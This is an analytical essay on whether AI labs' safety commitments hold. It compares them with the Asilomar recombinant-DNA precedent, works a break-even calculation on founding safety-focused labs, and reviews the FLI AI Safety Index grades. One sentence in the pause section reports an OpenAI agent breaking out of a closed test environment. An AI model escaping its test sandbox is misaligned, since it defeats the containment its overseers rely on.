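Biologists did much better with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumors in rodents, and other biologists worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, so Berg postponed the experiment. By 1973 Herbert Boyer, Stanley Cohen and their colleagues had found a simple way to copy foreign genes in bacteria, which meant that many laboratories could soon do similar work.

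In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including Boyer, Cohen and James Watson, publicly asked biologists everywhere to postpone the experiments that most worried the group. These included giving bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and splicing DNA from tumor viruses into them. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied.

About 140 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast, with lawyers and journalists present. They sorted experiments by how dangerous they seemed and agreed on precautions for each class. Riskier work would need sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside them, and scientists would put off a few experiments. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the American research, made similar rules a condition of its grants. It began to relax them a few years later, after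 the work proved safer than many had feared.

These people were knowledgeable insiders who had invented the techniques. They also met Hanson's demand for something concrete, because they were making rules for particular experiments that someone could do the following month. They could wait because they had no product to sell and, unlike Szilard's physicists, weren't facing a war. Boyer didn't co-found Genentech, one of the first companies to use the method, until 1976.

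Asilomar also had limits. The organizers set aside biological weapons and the ethics of altering people, and they hoped that regulating themselves would keep legislators away. Since the feared accidents never happened, it is hard to show that the rules prevented any. But the scientists stopped before they knew whether the danger was real, and they started again under enforceable rules.

### The case for building AI carefully, and the case against

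The founders of the leading AI companies are closer to Berg's position than to Drexler's, because they are experts in the technology they worry about. But they chose to build it at least as fast as their competitors. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives the latest version of Anthropic's reasons. He argues that developers' choices change the chance of disaster, unlike a roll of dice, where the odds are fixed. The chance depends, he says, on how carefully they train a model, what safeguards they add, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. Because a sizable number of developers can build powerful AI, he thinks these choices matter enormously.

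A careful developer who stays out of the race therefore leaves the choices to others. A company at the frontier can also study the strongest models directly, set an example that competitors may copy, and advise governments from experience. Altman made a simpler version of this argument in 2015, when he told Musk that someone other than Google should develop AI first.

Critics reply that people who feared AI have done much to speed up its development. Distrust of one careful group repeatedly led people to found another competitor, first OpenAI and then Anthropic. Several experts who graded companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) described Anthropic and OpenAI as "racing towards recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that builds better AI. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that the institute,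 a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks, published a statement in November 2026 condemning Anthropic for this race.

Nobody knows how much these companies sped up progress. Without them, Google might have reached the same point a year or two later, and that extra time would have been valuable to people trying to work out how to control such systems.

### A break-even sum

The two sides can agree about how the calculation works and disagree about the numbers. Suppose that some founders who care about safety are thinking of starting a laboratory. They have a 50% chance of reaching the frontier, and if they get there, a 40% chance that their safety commitments will hold. If both happen, the chance of an AI catastrophe falls by 5 percentage points, say from 20% to 15%. The expected benefit is

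0.5 × 0.4 × 5 points = 1 point

But another well-funded competitor speeds up the race and leaves everyone less time to prepare. If that adds 1.5 points to the chance of catastrophe, the laboratory makes the world half a point more dangerous, even though its founders are sincere. To break even, they need a chance h that their commitments hold, where

0.5 × h × 5 = 1.5, so h = 60%

All these numbers are invented, and the answer is very sensitive to them. Keeping the 50% chance of reaching the frontier, the break-even values of h are:

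| Cut in risk if commitments hold | Race costs 0.5 points | Race costs 1.5 points | Race costs 2.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 points | 40% | Impossible | Impossible |
| 5 points | 20% | 60% | 100% |
| 10 points | 10% | 30% | 50% |

The founders' chance of reaching the frontier may matter less than it seems, because a laboratory that fails probably does little to speed up the race. If all the harm comes from the cases where the laboratory succeeds, and it succeeds half the time, then an average of 1.5 points means 3 points when it succeeds. The founders then need h × 5 to be at least 3, so h must be at least 60%, as before, whatever their chance of success.

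Commitments can also hold in part. Suppose there is a 40% chance that they hold fully and another 40% chance that they hold well enough to cut the risk by 2 points. The expected benefit rises to 0.5 × (0.4 × 5 + 0.4 × 2) = 1.4 points, which almost offsets the downside.

The calculation also changes once a laboratory has reached the frontier, because most of the harm from joining the race has already happened. If its commitments have a 40% chance of holding, staying is worth 2 points, so it should stay if its further contribution to the race does less than 2 points of harm. Someone who thinks founding Anthropic was a mistake can therefore also think it would be wrong to close it now.

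### Have the commitments held?

OpenAI's founders tried to build their commitment into the structure of the organization. In 2019 they capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and anything above that was to go to the nonprofit. In late 2024 OpenAI planned to end the nonprofit's control of the business. It dropped that plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

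That October OpenAI became a public benefit corporation and dropped its six-year-old cap on profits. The nonprofit kept about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint the company's directors, and the attorneys general insisted that its safety committee be able to stop a release. Many of the remaining safeguards survived because state officials had the legal power to object.

Anthropic relied more on a written policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. The policy set out levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards that each would require. If the safeguards weren't ready, the company would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an online discussion of the policy, a critic recounts more than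 a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees said the policy tied the company to the mast, like Odysseus sailing past the Sirens. The critic had been asking about a separate promise not to push AI capabilities forward, and many employees denied that Anthropic had broken it.

In February 2026, version 3.0 of the policy dropped the commitment to pause. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call this version the policy's most significant update so far. Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to keep the parts that had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely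 think it broke its word, and that some now consider any laboratory's promises worthless.

The executive's reason is sensible, but Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too. A promise to stop alone is useful only if it holds when others don't stop, and Anthropic gave it up when others weren't stopping.

The new policy requires regular risk reports, outside review of some of them, and a public list of safety goals. By July, Anthropic had issued four further versions of the policy, and its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists changes to the thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. A company that both sets its thresholds and decides when it has reached them can always find a reason to move them, though better evidence can be a good one.

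That November, Anthropic announced that it had reached one such threshold, the point at which AI would double the pace at which AI capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's share-sale filing, in which Anthropic based this judgment on the models it expected to build rather than those it had. A day earlier, the company had written that its newest released model probably hadn't reached the threshold. Announcing a danger sign just before selling shares to the public looks like candor, although securities law also punishes companies that hide such signs from investors.

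Anthropic has kept other commitments. It promised to develop an internal method of breaking its own safeguards that would work at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to try. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished in October 2026, almost three months early. It also kept its limits on military use, which lost it a government contract and led to a dispute with the Pentagon.

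On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security work could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. OpenAI disclosed the same day that it had stopped training and testing its strongest models for a time after one of its agents broke out of a closed test environment in September, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Neither company had waited for the others to stop. Pausing releases is the weaker measure, since a company can still train stronger models and use them itself. But both companies did more than their written policies now require.

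### What the AI Safety Index measures

The Future of Life Institute's index is the broadest attempt to compare how companies behave. For the July 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence up to June 3 on nine companies, using 37 indicators in six areas. The evidence came from public documents and a questionnaire, which five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in the areas they knew, deciding for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged their grades for each area, and then averaged the areas. The table leaves out risk assessment, current harms and information sharing.

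| Company | Overall | Score out of 4.3 | Safety frameworks | Governance | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B− | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | C− | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C− | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | D− | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | F |
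| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F |

(One sentence of the report gives OpenAI a C+, for which a score of 2.28 is just too low.)

The three highest-scoring companies all began as small groups that set out to build AGI and talked early about its dangers. Their average score is 2.3, compared with 0.8 for the other six. This supports the claim that early commitment has a lasting effect on how a company behaves. But xAI is a counterexample. Musk had warned about AI for years and helped found OpenAI out of that concern, yet the reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

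The leading companies all do worst on existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate". Another made the familiar complaint of "safety-washing", in which companies sell their products as safer than the alternatives even though they differ only marginally on the largest risks.

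The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". If so, a leading company's example can weaken other companies' safety commitments as well as strengthen them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that companies are retreating from these voluntary promises before governments have replaced them with anything durable.

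The index has several weaknesses as a test. It relies mainly on what companies publish, so it rewards disclosure, and the institute can't check whether the companies' claims are true. Two of the 37 indicators are whether a company answered the institute's questionnaire and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement, organized by the institute, against building superintelligence. Most importantly for the break-even sum, the index only compares companies with one another, so Anthropic could deserve the highest grade and still have made the whole industry more dangerous by speeding it up.

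### Asking everyone to slow down

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing AI development. They wrote that AI research might soon accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition kept each company and country from slowing down alone. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, reprints the statement in his newsletter, *Import AI 467*, and puts the number of signers at about 1,337. He says they included the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, and chief scientists and co-founders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

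Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had already said they would support an option to slow down or pause. The Future of Life Institute notes that they attached heavy conditions. Well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, would have to stop at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. None of the three defined what would start a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

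On November 30 Altman and Brockman made a more specific proposal. Constantin reports that they want laboratories to agree on a series of limits on AI capability, and to show that they have enough safeguards before passing each one. They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. They didn't propose a first limit, name anyone to check compliance, or suggest a penalty for breaking the rules.

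Perplexity alone also looks like a poor basis for a limit, because reinforcement learning can improve a model's abilities without making it much better at predicting text, as happened with Claude Sonnet. A laboratory could therefore stay within the limit while its models became much more capable.

The appeals strengthen the position of a government that wants to regulate AI, because the people who build AI are saying publicly that they need regulating. The chemists who ran nanotechnology never gave Drexler that kind of public support. A company loses nothing by promising to stop if everybody else does, but the appeals may still be the best evidence that it helps to have worried people inside the leading companies.

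Berg's group paused first, for a few months, and worked out the rules during the pause. The AI companies want the rules first, mainly because they would lose far more by pausing. A biologist in 1974 risked losing credit for a discovery, whereas Anthropic has enormous leases to pay for and new shareholders to satisfy.

### The conditions for success

The four cases differ in ways that help to explain their results:

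| | Bioethics | Nanotechnology | Recombinant DNA | AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did others accept the early group as experts? | Yes, since doctors had neglected the subject | No | Yes, they had invented the methods | Yes |
| Was there something concrete to make rules for? | Yes, such as transplants | No | Yes, specific experiments | Yes, by the 2020s |
| Did the group stand to lose much money by restraint? | No | No | No | Yes, a great deal |
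| Who could enforce the rules? | Courts and hospital accreditors | Nobody | The main research funder | Mostly the companies themselves |

Being early seems to help only if a group is also accepted as expert, since Drexler's circle gained little from a head start of more than a decade. A group that starts early should therefore do technical work before it seeks publicity, and stay on good terms with scientists in neighboring fields. The bioethicists had an easier time because the neighboring profession didn't want to do the work itself.

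Timing matters in the way Hanson described, though less strictly. The biologists at Asilomar acted within about two years of the key experiment, when there was something definite to regulate and almost nobody had invested in it. That interval can be short, and in AI it may hardly have existed, because investors were already spending heavily on language models by the time anyone could study their dangers in detail. A group that waits for a concrete design may find that investors have already committed money, which is a good argument for training people beforehand.

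The hardest condition to meet is that the commitment survives when keeping it puts the company at a disadvantage. OpenAI's cap on profits and Anthropic's promise to pause both came from people who very probably meant them, but the companies dropped them when they needed capital or came under pressure from competitors. The rules for recombinant DNA lasted until the evidence justified relaxing them, because a biologist who ignored them could lose a grant. In the break-even sum, an outside enforcer raises the chance that commitments hold. If it binds every company, it also reduces the harm from racing, since no company gains by skipping the rules to move faster.

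Founders who start a laboratory for the sake of safety are therefore relying partly on governments to enforce their commitments. If they expect no outside enforcement, the record so far offers little reason to think their most demanding commitments have even a 60% chance of holding. In that case, they would probably do more good by training researchers or writing rules than by adding another competitor.
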